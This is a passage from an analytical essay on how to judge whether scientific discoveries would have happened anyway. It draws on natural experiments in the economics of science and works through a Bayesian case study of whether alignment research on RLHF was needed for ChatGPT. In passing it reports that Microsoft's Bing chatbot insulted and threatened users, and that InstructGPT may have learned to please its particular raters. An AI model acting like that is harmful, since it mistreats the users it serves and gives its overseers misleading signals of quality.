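- Everyone in a small field states that they were nowhere near the result, though they may only be being gracious.
- Someone loses a proof, and people recognise it as a major advance when it turns up forty years later.
- A donor funds a neglected subject heavily, and results follow. The donor may have heard that results were close, but this writer doubts that donors can predict so well.

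The same reply adds that a discovery can matter a great deal even if it only hastens the next ones. If important discoveries must come in a fixed order, one a year, making one a year early also brings every later one forward by a year. This holds only if nothing else limits the later discoveries. If they must also wait for cheaper computing, making the first discovery early does not bring them forward.

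One commenter in the thread proposed Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to explain how models such as neural networks learn from data. Another asked whether it was basically a new way of talking about the breadth of optima, meaning how far a network's settings can move without making its answers worse. A defender replied that this was true only in the sense that Newton's law of gravitation is a new way of talking about falling objects. Watanabe had many predecessors if his theory is described broadly as work on the breadth of optima, but he may have had none if it is described by its specific mathematics.

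### Language models that have read only old books

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models only on text from before a certain date. Such a model could in principle show what was within reach at the time, because its training text doesn't cover what happened next. Demis Hassabis has proposed a "1911 cutoff" test, in which a system trained without general relativity would have to arrive at something like it, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the system only the observations of the time and some consistency requirements, and mentions one recent attempt of this kind, Machina Mirabilis.

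Ordinary language models are unsuitable for judging whether a discovery would have come anyway, because their training data includes the histories. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two candidates was a real reinterpretation of the evidence, as special relativity was of Lorentz's theory. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the names were included. When the researchers disguised the names but kept the statistics, it was right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that the model was relying on memorized answers, though the test covered only five episodes, two of which the researchers had constructed as controls.

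Prompting a modern model to write as someone from the past doesn't work well either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that leading models did not produce convincing results this way. The researchers also trained GPT-1914, a small model, on books published between 1880 and 1914. The paper calls training only on period text the one method sure to avoid anachronism, but the small model's writing was less fluent and coherent than the real sources. Larger models have followed. *Introducing talkie* reports training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931.

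Even these models need checking, because a scanned book from 1905 may come with a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for later text in the training data with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model has information about an event after its cutoff, later text has got into its training data. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove the data is clean, because the model might have learned it from a later account. A modern model also helped choose the events and score the answers, which favours events that modern models have information about.

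If a model trained only on material from before a discovery produced the idea behind it, that would be good evidence that the ingredients were available. Failure would be weak evidence that they were missing, because today's models of this kind are much less capable than the scientists they stand in for. The experimenter can also give the model too much help. Hacking holds that the contingent part of science is often which question gets asked, and an experimenter who gives a model exactly the observations that troubled Einstein and asks for a consistent theory has already supplied the question.

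A recent technique would be easier to test, because far more text survives from the years before it. For chain-of-thought prompting, researchers could train a model on text from before June 2020, describe GPT-3's failures at multiplication to it, and ask it a thousand times what to try. The share of answers that suggest writing out the steps would give a rough idea of how obvious the trick was. The researchers would also have to include other problems with GPT-3, such as its tendency to repeat itself, so that the question didn't point to the answer.

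## Natural experiments in the economics of science

A language model with a cutoff date could help show whether an idea was within reach, but not how much slower the work would have gone without a particular grant, colleague or journal. Nobody can rerun ten years of research with one of them missing, so economists of science look for natural experiments, which are events outside scientists' control that changed conditions for some of them but not for others like them. The German dismissals of 1933 were one such event, and races between teams working on the same protein allow a similar comparison. The difficult part is finding people, projects or fields that were alike beforehand.

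### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a leading scientist dies and other people then publish fewer papers in the same subfield. The death may have had nothing to do with it, since subfields of biology tend to grow for some years and then fade. Comparing the subfield with one that lost nobody doesn't solve the problem either, because the two may always have differed. The usual solution, difference in differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

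effect = (after − before in the affected group) − (after − before in the comparison group)

In this invented example, the figures are average numbers of papers per subfield per year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields that lost a leading scientist | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Similar subfields that did not | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Difference in differences | | | +2 |

Output fell in both groups, but it fell by two papers a year less in the affected subfields, so the estimated effect of a death is two additional papers a year. A before-and-after comparison of the affected subfields alone would have attributed a loss of two papers a year to the death. The affected subfields kept 90 per cent of their output and the comparison subfields kept 80 per cent, so the affected subfields produced 12.5 per cent more than expected from the comparison group (0.90/0.80 = 1.125).

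The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the deaths. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether they changed in parallel in the years before the deaths. The two invented labs in the hiring example did not change in parallel beforehand.

### Deaths of star scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. These stars had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties. The economists matched nearly all of them with a coauthor of a surviving star who had a similar career age, output and history of collaboration. After a star died, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals they published in, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

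The loss became statistically clear only after three or four years, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. It was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, but no larger when the star had ties to the panels that award government grants. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a well-connected patron.

The main weakness is the comparison group. Coauthors of elite scientists made up 65 per cent of the faculty in the data, so a death may also have hurt many of the people assumed to be unaffected. In that case the true loss was larger than the estimate.

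The design also left out everyone who had never worked with the star. In their 2019 study, Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared subfields instead of people. They took each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life and used a PubMed program to find similar articles. The program compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores citations and coauthorship. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had led a 1998 paper on yeast in *Science*, and the program returned 72 related articles. One of the comparison subfields came from a hepatitis C paper in *Science*, also from 1998, led by a living scientist of similar standing. The study covered 452 deaths, with 3,076 affected subfields and 31,142 comparison subfields.

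After a star scientist died, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, which could be due to chance. After five years the other scientists had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of them had done little or no work in the subfield before, they drew on more recent research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few stars had formal power to keep them out, since only three had sat on grant panels in their last five years and three others had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist.

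This is useful evidence about whether others would have done a missing scientist's work, which historians usually have to guess when they imagine a scientist's absence. On average, other people made up the missing volume of work within about five years but approached it differently, so the stars seem to have affected the form of the research more than its amount.

About half the stars died after a long illness and could have arranged for a successor, though the main results also held for sudden deaths alone. A more serious limit is that the study does not count the work newcomers gave up to enter the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to sciences in which a few very large teams do most of the work, which fairly describes frontier AI.

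### Genes and journals out of reach

Other economists have studied what happens when scientists lose access to knowledge. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released its gene sequences for anyone to use. In 2001 a private firm, Celera, published its own draft of the genome. Companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence before making a product from any gene that only Celera had sequenced. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

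*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) identified 1,682 Celera genes among 27,882. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers linking them to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 per cent of Celera's genes were used in a genetic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the others.

Comparing Celera's genes directly with the public project's is unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first. Williams found that Celera's genes had already attracted fewer papers before anyone sequenced them. She therefore compared each gene with itself over time, and found about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's terms applied. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict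 the year it became public, so the two groups were probably alike. The share of genes with a known link to a trait remained lower in the 2003 group, and the data were consistent with each year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year of research. Across her comparisons, Celera's terms reduced later work by about 20 to 30 per cent.

The 20 to 30 per cent figure estimates the harm from Celera's licensing terms, by comparison with a history in which Celera existed without them. It does not measure Celera's overall effect. After the firm announced its plans, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, so Celera may have sped up research on the whole genome while slowing work on some genes.

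The First World War cut scientists off from research on the other side. Deliveries of scientific journals between the Allies and the Central Powers slowed severely, conferences stopped, and Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 to compare fields that had relied on top research from the other side, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914, the American biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'.

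Scientists probably cited less recent enemy research because they had not seen it. Citations to it fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home, but citations to enemy research from before the war did not drop in the same way, and patriotism would have reduced both. Scientists might also have published less because of wartime disruption, so Iaria and colleagues allowed for separate changes over time in each field on each side. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

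These checks would miss a disruption that struck particular fields in particular countries and coincided with reliance on foreign work. The war ended letters and visits as well as journals, so the 30 per cent isn't the effect of reading alone. Scientists who relied on the top 1 per cent of research lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the top 3 per cent. Scientists of above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest.

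### Grants near the cutoff

Funding agencies score applications and pay for the best until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is usually about as good as one just below it, so a later difference between the two applicants is probably due to the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared applications just above and below the funding cutoff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, using data from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant was worth about $1.7 million and led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 per cent. One likely reason for the small effect is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to the effect of refusing one borderline grant, but a very poor guide to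 the effect of closing the agency. It also reveals little about the effect of funding the applications with the best scores, because no similar applications went unfunded.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced NIH funding to patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. NIH review panels specialise in areas of science, while separate institutes, most of them devoted to particular diseases, hold the budgets. An application's chances therefore depend partly on which others its panel happened to score and on how much money its institute had that year. As a result, some research areas get more money than their quality alone would have earned, and the study used these chance differences in funding as its natural experiment.

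A study issued as an NBER working paper estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net 2.3 additional private patents. NBER's summary of the study, *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), gives 3.1. These figures imply a cost per patent of about $4.3 million and $3.2 million respectively, so the estimate evidently depends on details of the calculation. It also relies on patent citations, which are an imperfect record of influence.

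Kyle Myers (2020) estimated the cost of getting scientists to change research topics. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a named topic, and Myers compared these topics with the earlier work of scientists who did and didn't apply. Getting a scientist to change topic even slightly took a great deal of money. The main weakness is that scientists choose whether to apply, so the result relies on a model of that choice. If the result is right, a researcher who fails to get a grant for an alignment project will probably continue with something close to their previous work, which helps a historian judge what would have happened without the grant.

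### Drugs and a smaller NIH

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Clancy, Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat investigated which modern drugs rest on research that a much smaller NIH would not have funded. As Clancy describes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, they ranked the grants awarded from 1980 to 2007 by review score, labelled the lowest 40 per cent "at-risk", and looked for links between those grants and the patents on new drugs.

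MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the counts for 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023.

| Counting rule | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges support from an at-risk grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| At least a quarter of the patents' citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 11.7% |
| A patent cites at least one paper from an at-risk grant | about 286 | 51.4% |

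Most headlines used the 51.4 per cent, but a drug easily counts towards that figure because its patents need to cite only one at-risk paper. If 40 per cent of NIH-funded papers were at risk, and a drug's patents cited four of them at random, the chance that at least one was at risk would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. In the actual data, 59.4 per cent of the drugs cited some NIH-funded paper, and 87 per cent of those cited an at-risk one. The 51.4 per cent therefore mainly reflects the fact that drug patents cite several papers each.

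This study has no comparison group, so it is an accounting exercise rather than a natural experiment. It doesn't estimate how many of the papers would have appeared with other funding, or how many of the drugs could have been developed without those papers. The researchers accept this, and add that they may have missed some influence because they excluded grants after 2007 and research that influenced a drug indirectly, through another paper. Clancy reports no sign that drugs linked to at-risk grants were worse than the others. This matters because a budget cut would do much less harm if it removed only grants that led to poor drugs.

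A historian of alignment could easily produce a number like 51.4 per cent by counting the lab techniques whose documentation cites at least one alignment paper. Publishing all three counts, as these researchers did, would be better.

### What an average shows about a single case

Difference-in-differences and cutoff studies estimate an average over many projects. They can't establish whether a particular agenda caused a particular technique, because nobody can observe the same project both with and without its funding. Suppose that refusing each of 100 grants would have delayed the techniques they led to by three months on average. That average would result if every technique were three months late, or if 95 arrived on time and the other five were five years late. In the second case, a funder would want to know which five grants made the difference, and the average doesn't identify them.

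An average effect can still provide a base rate, meaning how often something happens in similar cases, which is a more defensible starting point for process tracing than a guess. If grants raise publications by 7 per cent, funded scientists write 107 papers for every 100 they would have written without the grants. So at least 7 of the 107 papers, or about 6.5 per cent, would not have been written without the grants. The share may be higher, because the grants might also have drawn scientists away from other papers they would have written.

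Suppose a historian wants to know whether one of those papers needed its grant, and starts with odds of 7 to 100 that it did. A dated notebook shows that the idea first came up a month after the money arrived. The historian judges this ten times as likely if the paper needed the grant as if it didn't, so the odds become 70 to 100, a probability of 41 per cent. A historian who started from even odds would have reached 91 per cent with the same notebook.

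The base rate has to come from similar cases, and American medicine isn't very similar to alignment. A medical researcher who missed an NIH grant could often apply elsewhere. An alignment researcher in 2016 had few other funders, so a larger share of the funded work probably depended on the grants. By 2026 AI companies employ many people on the same problems, so the share is probably lower. Subgroup results, such as the much larger losses among productive scientists after 1914, can help a historian choose a closer comparison.

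### Three candidate designs for alignment

No published study seems to have used any of the three events below to measure the effect of alignment funding or training. The sample sizes are rough guesses.

| Event | Comparison group | Likely sample |
|---|---|---|
| The FTX Future Fund collapses, November 2022 | AI safety grantees whom the fund had already paid in full | Perhaps 30 grantees still owed money, and a similar number paid |
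| OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team, May 2024 | Safety teams elsewhere that stayed together | One team, against perhaps ten others |
| Training programmes turn away applicants near the cutoff | Those who narrowly got in | About 30 on each side per round |

Sample size matters because small groups differ by chance. For a yes-or-no outcome that about half the people achieve, such as still working on alignment two years later, the smallest difference that a study with n people in each group can reliably detect is roughly

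2.8 × √(0.5/n).

The 2.8 comes from the usual standards of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. With 30 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 36 percentage points to meet those standards.

**The FTX Future Fund** was a charitable fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, that supported AI safety and other causes. It reported about 260 grants and investments by the end of June 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and some grantees never received money they had been promised. The timing was unrelated to the quality of their research, so comparing them with grantees who had been paid could help show how losing funding affects research. But other funders offered to help the stranded grantees, and those who had been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back, so the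 bankruptcy affected both groups. ChatGPT also came out 19 days after the filing and changed what people in the field worked on. If large grants were paid in instalments and small ones all at once, the two groups would have differed from the start. The comparison could probably detect a collapse in the stranded projects, but not a delay of a few months.

The Superalignment team is a weaker case because OpenAI did not close it at random. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike publicly complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. Its work may therefore have slowed months before the closure, in which case the comparison would fail the check for parallel trends. Some of the staff continued similar research at Anthropic, so a fall in OpenAI's papers would partly reflect research that had moved there. Only one team was affected, so even if its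 output fell further than that of each of ten comparison teams, this would happen by chance one time in eleven.

A researcher could instead copy the study of funerals and ask whether outsiders took up the team's topics, such as using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. But there would be only a handful of topics to study, and nearly every topic in the field was growing. The team's $10 million programme of outside grants looks more promising, since it had far more applicants than it could fund. To compare applicants just above and below the cutoff, researchers would need OpenAI's scores for those applications.

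Admission cutoffs are the most promising natural experiment, because programmes such as MATS repeat it with every round. Ten rounds, with 30 people on each side of the cutoff in every round, would be enough to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. The result would put MATS's figure of 80 per cent of alumni working on AI safety in context by showing how many people who narrowly missed a place went into the field anyway.

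A comparison of applicants just above and just below a mentoring programme's cutoff could be unreliable for several reasons. Mentors often choose their own scholars, so there may be no single score or clear cutoff. Rejected applicants can reapply six months later or join a similar programme, which would make the effect look smaller. Reviewers may also raise a favourite's score to get them past the cutoff, in which case applicants just above it would have been more likely to succeed anyway. The comparison would measure career outcomes, so linking those to a technique would take a further study.

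A programme could avoid the problems with scores by drawing lots among its borderline applicants. The British Academy has awarded some of its small research grants this way since 2022. If a programme had 30 borderline applicants for 15 places in every round, ten rounds would give 150 accepted and 150 rejected applicants, enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. The programme would have to keep in touch with the people it rejected, which training programmes currently have little reason to do.

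## The methods applied to a technique: RLHF in ChatGPT

Labs were not randomly assigned to train language models on human preferences, so anyone who asks whether alignment research led to the use of RLHF in ChatGPT has only one case to study. The outcome is ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI trained with RLHF and released on 30 November 2022. The alignment research is the programme that Paul Christiano and others pursued from 2015, in the belief that training AI systems on people's judgments was a first step towards overseeing systems more capable than people.

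### From simulated robots to a chatbot

Published papers give most of the dates, and Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, fills in what happened between them.

- 2011 to 2014: Riad Akrour and colleagues publish methods that let a machine learn a task from a person's choices between its attempts.
- 2015: Christiano writes his first post on training AI with human evaluations.
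- June 2017: Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, have people choose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agent learns Atari games and simulated movement, and it picks up some new behaviours from about an hour of a person's time.
- Mid-2017: Alec Radford helps Christiano to try the method on a small language model. It doesn't look promising enough to scale up.
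- September 2019: a team that Geoffrey Irving had started at OpenAI the year before publishes its work on training a version of GPT-2 on human preferences.
- September 2020: the team, now under Christiano, publishes a follow-up on summarising text. He considers the method nearly ready for products.
- December 2021: OpenAI publishes WebGPT, which learns from people's comparisons of its answers.
- March 2022: the InstructGPT paper applies RLHF to a broad range of written instructions.
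- November 2022: OpenAI releases text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model for developers, and two days later ChatGPT.

The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes the 2017 paper as extending earlier methods to deep learning. The 2017 paper's contribution was to show that the method was affordable. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical.

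Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the recipe that OpenAI largely reused for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from a set of some 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, such that

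probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the supervised model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

There is little doubt about who did this work. OpenAI's alignment team wrote the InstructGPT paper, which credits the 2017 method, follows the procedure of the 2019 and 2020 papers, and lists Christiano, Leike and Schulman among its authors. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo writes that ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code, and that a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This evidence does not establish what would have happened without the agenda.

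### Four rival explanations

A historian first has to decide what to remove from the history. In 2017 Christiano considered using feedback generated by a program instead of by people, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to human feedback. Reversing that decision would require only a very small change to history, but Christiano would probably have moved on to human feedback soon afterwards, so this counterfactual would show little about the agenda's effect. A better one is that OpenAI and DeepMind reject the whole project in 2017 and its members work on other problems at the same companies.

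Even this change has a cotenability problem, because Amodei gave human feedback as one of his reasons for wanting stronger language models. Without the project, GPT-3 might have arrived later too. The scores below hold GPT-3's date fixed, so they probably slightly understate the agenda's importance.

The rivals are then:

- Necessity: without the agenda, no major lab would have released a chatbot trained with RLHF within five years of November 2022.
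- Hastening: a lab would have done so, but between six months and five years late.
- Product needs: a lab would have done so within six months, because companies selling language models needed them to follow instructions.
- Supervised training: ChatGPT would have had much the same reception if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues, without reinforcement learning.

The necessity, hastening and product-needs hypotheses are mutually exclusive by definition. The supervised-training hypothesis is about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF at all. It could be true alongside any of the other three, so it is calculated separately.

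### Christiano against Habryka

Christiano published his retrospective in January 2023, when many people in the field were blaming RLHF for the excitement over ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He said it would matter more over time, but that other people would certainly have developed it by then. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

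They disagree less about timing than they seem to. Christiano wrote that his team worked on RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. He was claiming that his team hastened the technique, but he denied that the head start did much for ChatGPT. He attributed ChatGPT's success instead to OpenAI building it for ordinary users to talk to, making it easy to try, and releasing it to a public that hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

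Habryka's best evidence is his observation that, in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind had built Sparrow by then, but under Irving, so it doesn't count by Habryka's standard either.

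Christiano answered by pointing to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3, and in Christiano's view "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka disagreed. He thought Schulman himself cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Neither of them quotes Schulman, though they could have asked him.

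Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, provided what looked like a test in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened users. Relying on a guess by Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it, Habryka took Sydney to be the result of a few months' work with the next-best method after RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". A commenter objected that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did not, although both were trained without reinforcement learning. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

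Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges while keeping the product running. Christiano had said that simple fixes like this could solve many obvious problems, but the limit also made the chatbot a worse product.

### Weeks of acceleration

Habryka and Christiano also estimated how much the release of ChatGPT had shortened the time until AI matches people at most work. Habryka started from a guess that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable, partly because people credit so many causes with such large effects that the total would far exceed the real variation in investment. Another commenter pointed out that the variances should be added instead of the effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

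Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that he was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano found an increase of 2 to 5 per cent plausible and estimated that progress would have been one to four weeks slower without the release. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building very capable systems, perhaps contributing three to five times as much per dollar. He also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that the release had sped up progress by eight to sixteen weeks.

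Both figures describe the release of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF's share is smaller. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accounts for four to eight weeks or more. Some of that effect would have happened without the agenda if another team had been ready with RLHF. In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Nobody can check any of these numbers, because powerful AI hasn't arrived yet.

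### Which model lost to the small one?

Ngo returned to the dispute in 2026 and sided with Habryka. He challenged Christiano's claim about supervised training by quoting OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, which reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to answers from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo added in brackets that the larger model was "trained with supervised fine-tuning, as per Figure 1 from the paper". If he were right, RLHF would have beaten supervised training with less than a hundredth of the parameters, which would be strong evidence against Christiano's claim.

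The bracket is wrong. The model that lost to the small one was plain GPT-3, as Ouyang and colleagues state in the figure's caption. The 175-billion-parameter supervised model is the baseline, and the figure shows how often raters preferred each model's answers to the baseline's. The text adds that InstructGPT and the losing model have the same architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. The small model had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while plain GPT-3 had neither. The result therefore shows that some training on human data helps a great deal, which Christiano never denied.

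The paper does contain the comparison that Ngo needed. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the supervised model, then the models with reinforcement learning. The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size about 73 per cent of the time, and beat plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. On the reward model's scale those are gaps of 1.0 and 1.7, so reinforcement learning would account for more than half of the total gain. This arithmetic is rough, as the prompted model shows. InstructGPT beat it 71 per cent of the time, which would put it slightly above the supervised model on the same scale, but the raters ranked it below.

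Ngo cites an objection from Beth Barnes, who founded METR, that InstructGPT had probably learned to please the particular people who rated it. He first wrote that this didn't change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this by hiring raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did, but they came from the same suppliers, and Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

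Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis's remark that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Hassabis was contrasting Sparrow with "raw networks", so his remark, like the 1.3-billion result, doesn't show how RLHF compares with supervised training, which is the comparison that matters here.

Supervised training did worse when the examples came from academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, which other groups had assembled in 2021. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. One reason is that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of customers' requests, while the public collections concentrate on tasks that a program can mark. The rival therefore depends on somebody collecting good examples of what users ask for.

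### Would supervised training have served as well?

Another comparison is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, released in early 2022, which learned to imitate answers that raters had scored highly, and its text-davinci-003, which used reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested "real but modest effects", though the two models may also have differed in other ways, such as their original training data. Another commenter, who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation several times, found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

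Some people in the thread also call the training of text-davinci-002 a form of RLHF, because the ratings act as rewards. If so, it is a poor test of the rival, because it relied on the same paid raters and much of the same experience. A purer test would use only dialogues written by people.

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, like all those that follow.

| Evidence | If supervised training would have served as well | If RLHF mattered | Likelihood ratio |
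|---|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Side-by-side tests of the two developer models showed modest differences | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |
| Bing's chatbot behaved badly | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| The small InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The Bing figures allow for an even chance that Gwern guessed right about its training. From even odds, the four ratios give

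1 × 0.50 × 1.75 × 0.64 × 1.00 = 0.56,

or a 36 per cent probability that supervised training would have served as well. If the small model really had beaten a supervised one, the last row might read 0.10 and 0.60, and the probability would drop to about 8 per cent. A misread figure therefore does more to the answer than any of the genuine evidence. Confirming Gwern's guess would lower the 36 per cent only to 27.

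A supervised model was available to developers for most of 2022 without causing much public excitement. That might be because it lacked RLHF or because it lacked a free chat window. The timing of the releases does almost nothing to separate these explanations, since OpenAI introduced both within two days. Chat also made up only 8 per cent of the requests in the InstructGPT data, so OpenAI's customers weren't obviously asking for a chatbot.

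### Would another lab have built it?

The next table scores the rivals that concern timing.

| Evidence | Necessity | Hastening | Product needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers outside the agenda trained models on human preferences before 2017, and on human feedback in translation and dialogue soon after | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| By November 2022 no lab without shared staff was known to have an RLHF pipeline for large language models | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
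| Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Meta released a chatbot model trained with RLHF in July 2023 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four together | 0.053 | 0.252 | 0.122 |

With a prior of one third for each hypothesis, the posterior probabilities are 12 per cent for necessity, 59 per cent for hastening and 28 per cent for product needs. Meta's quick success is weak evidence because its engineers could read the InstructGPT paper. LaMDA has no separate row because Google is already counted among the labs without a pipeline.

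Removing one piece of evidence at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Change to the calculation | Necessity | Hastening | Product needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 59% | 28% |
| Leave out the outside work on human feedback | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Leave out the missing pipelines | 6% | 40% | 54% |
| Leave out Schulman | 16% | 60% | 24% |
| Leave out Meta | 15% | 57% | 27% |
| Raise the missing pipelines to 0.60 under product needs | 9% | 42% | 49% |

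Schulman barely affects the result, though Christiano and Habryka argued about him at some length. The outside work on human feedback makes necessity unlikely, and that work is well documented. Hastening ranks above product needs only because of the missing pipelines, which are much less reliable evidence. Christiano could fairly say that before ChatGPT no company had a strong commercial reason to build a pipeline, in which case 0.25 is too low. Labs also don't announce every internal experiment, and a company that had seen the InstructGPT paper might have planned to copy it later.

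Ngo's own argument gives some support to the rival explanation based on product needs. He writes that little distinguishes the RLHF papers from what a "prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done. If he is right, someone with no interest in alignment could have done the same work, and the alignment researchers were easier to replace than his criticism of them suggests. He could answer that few people had such foresight. The public record supports that answer, since nearly all the people who kept working on human feedback for language models from 2017 to 2020, when it made no money, belonged to one circle.

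The agenda made a real difference to ChatGPT's success only if RLHF would have taken at least six more months without it and RLHF mattered. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.72 × 0.64, or about 46 per cent. That is probably too high, because the more RLHF mattered, the harder other labs would have tried to build it. Christiano points out that the most likely world in which other people never adopt RLHF is one where cruder methods work just as well.

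### What has replaced RLHF since

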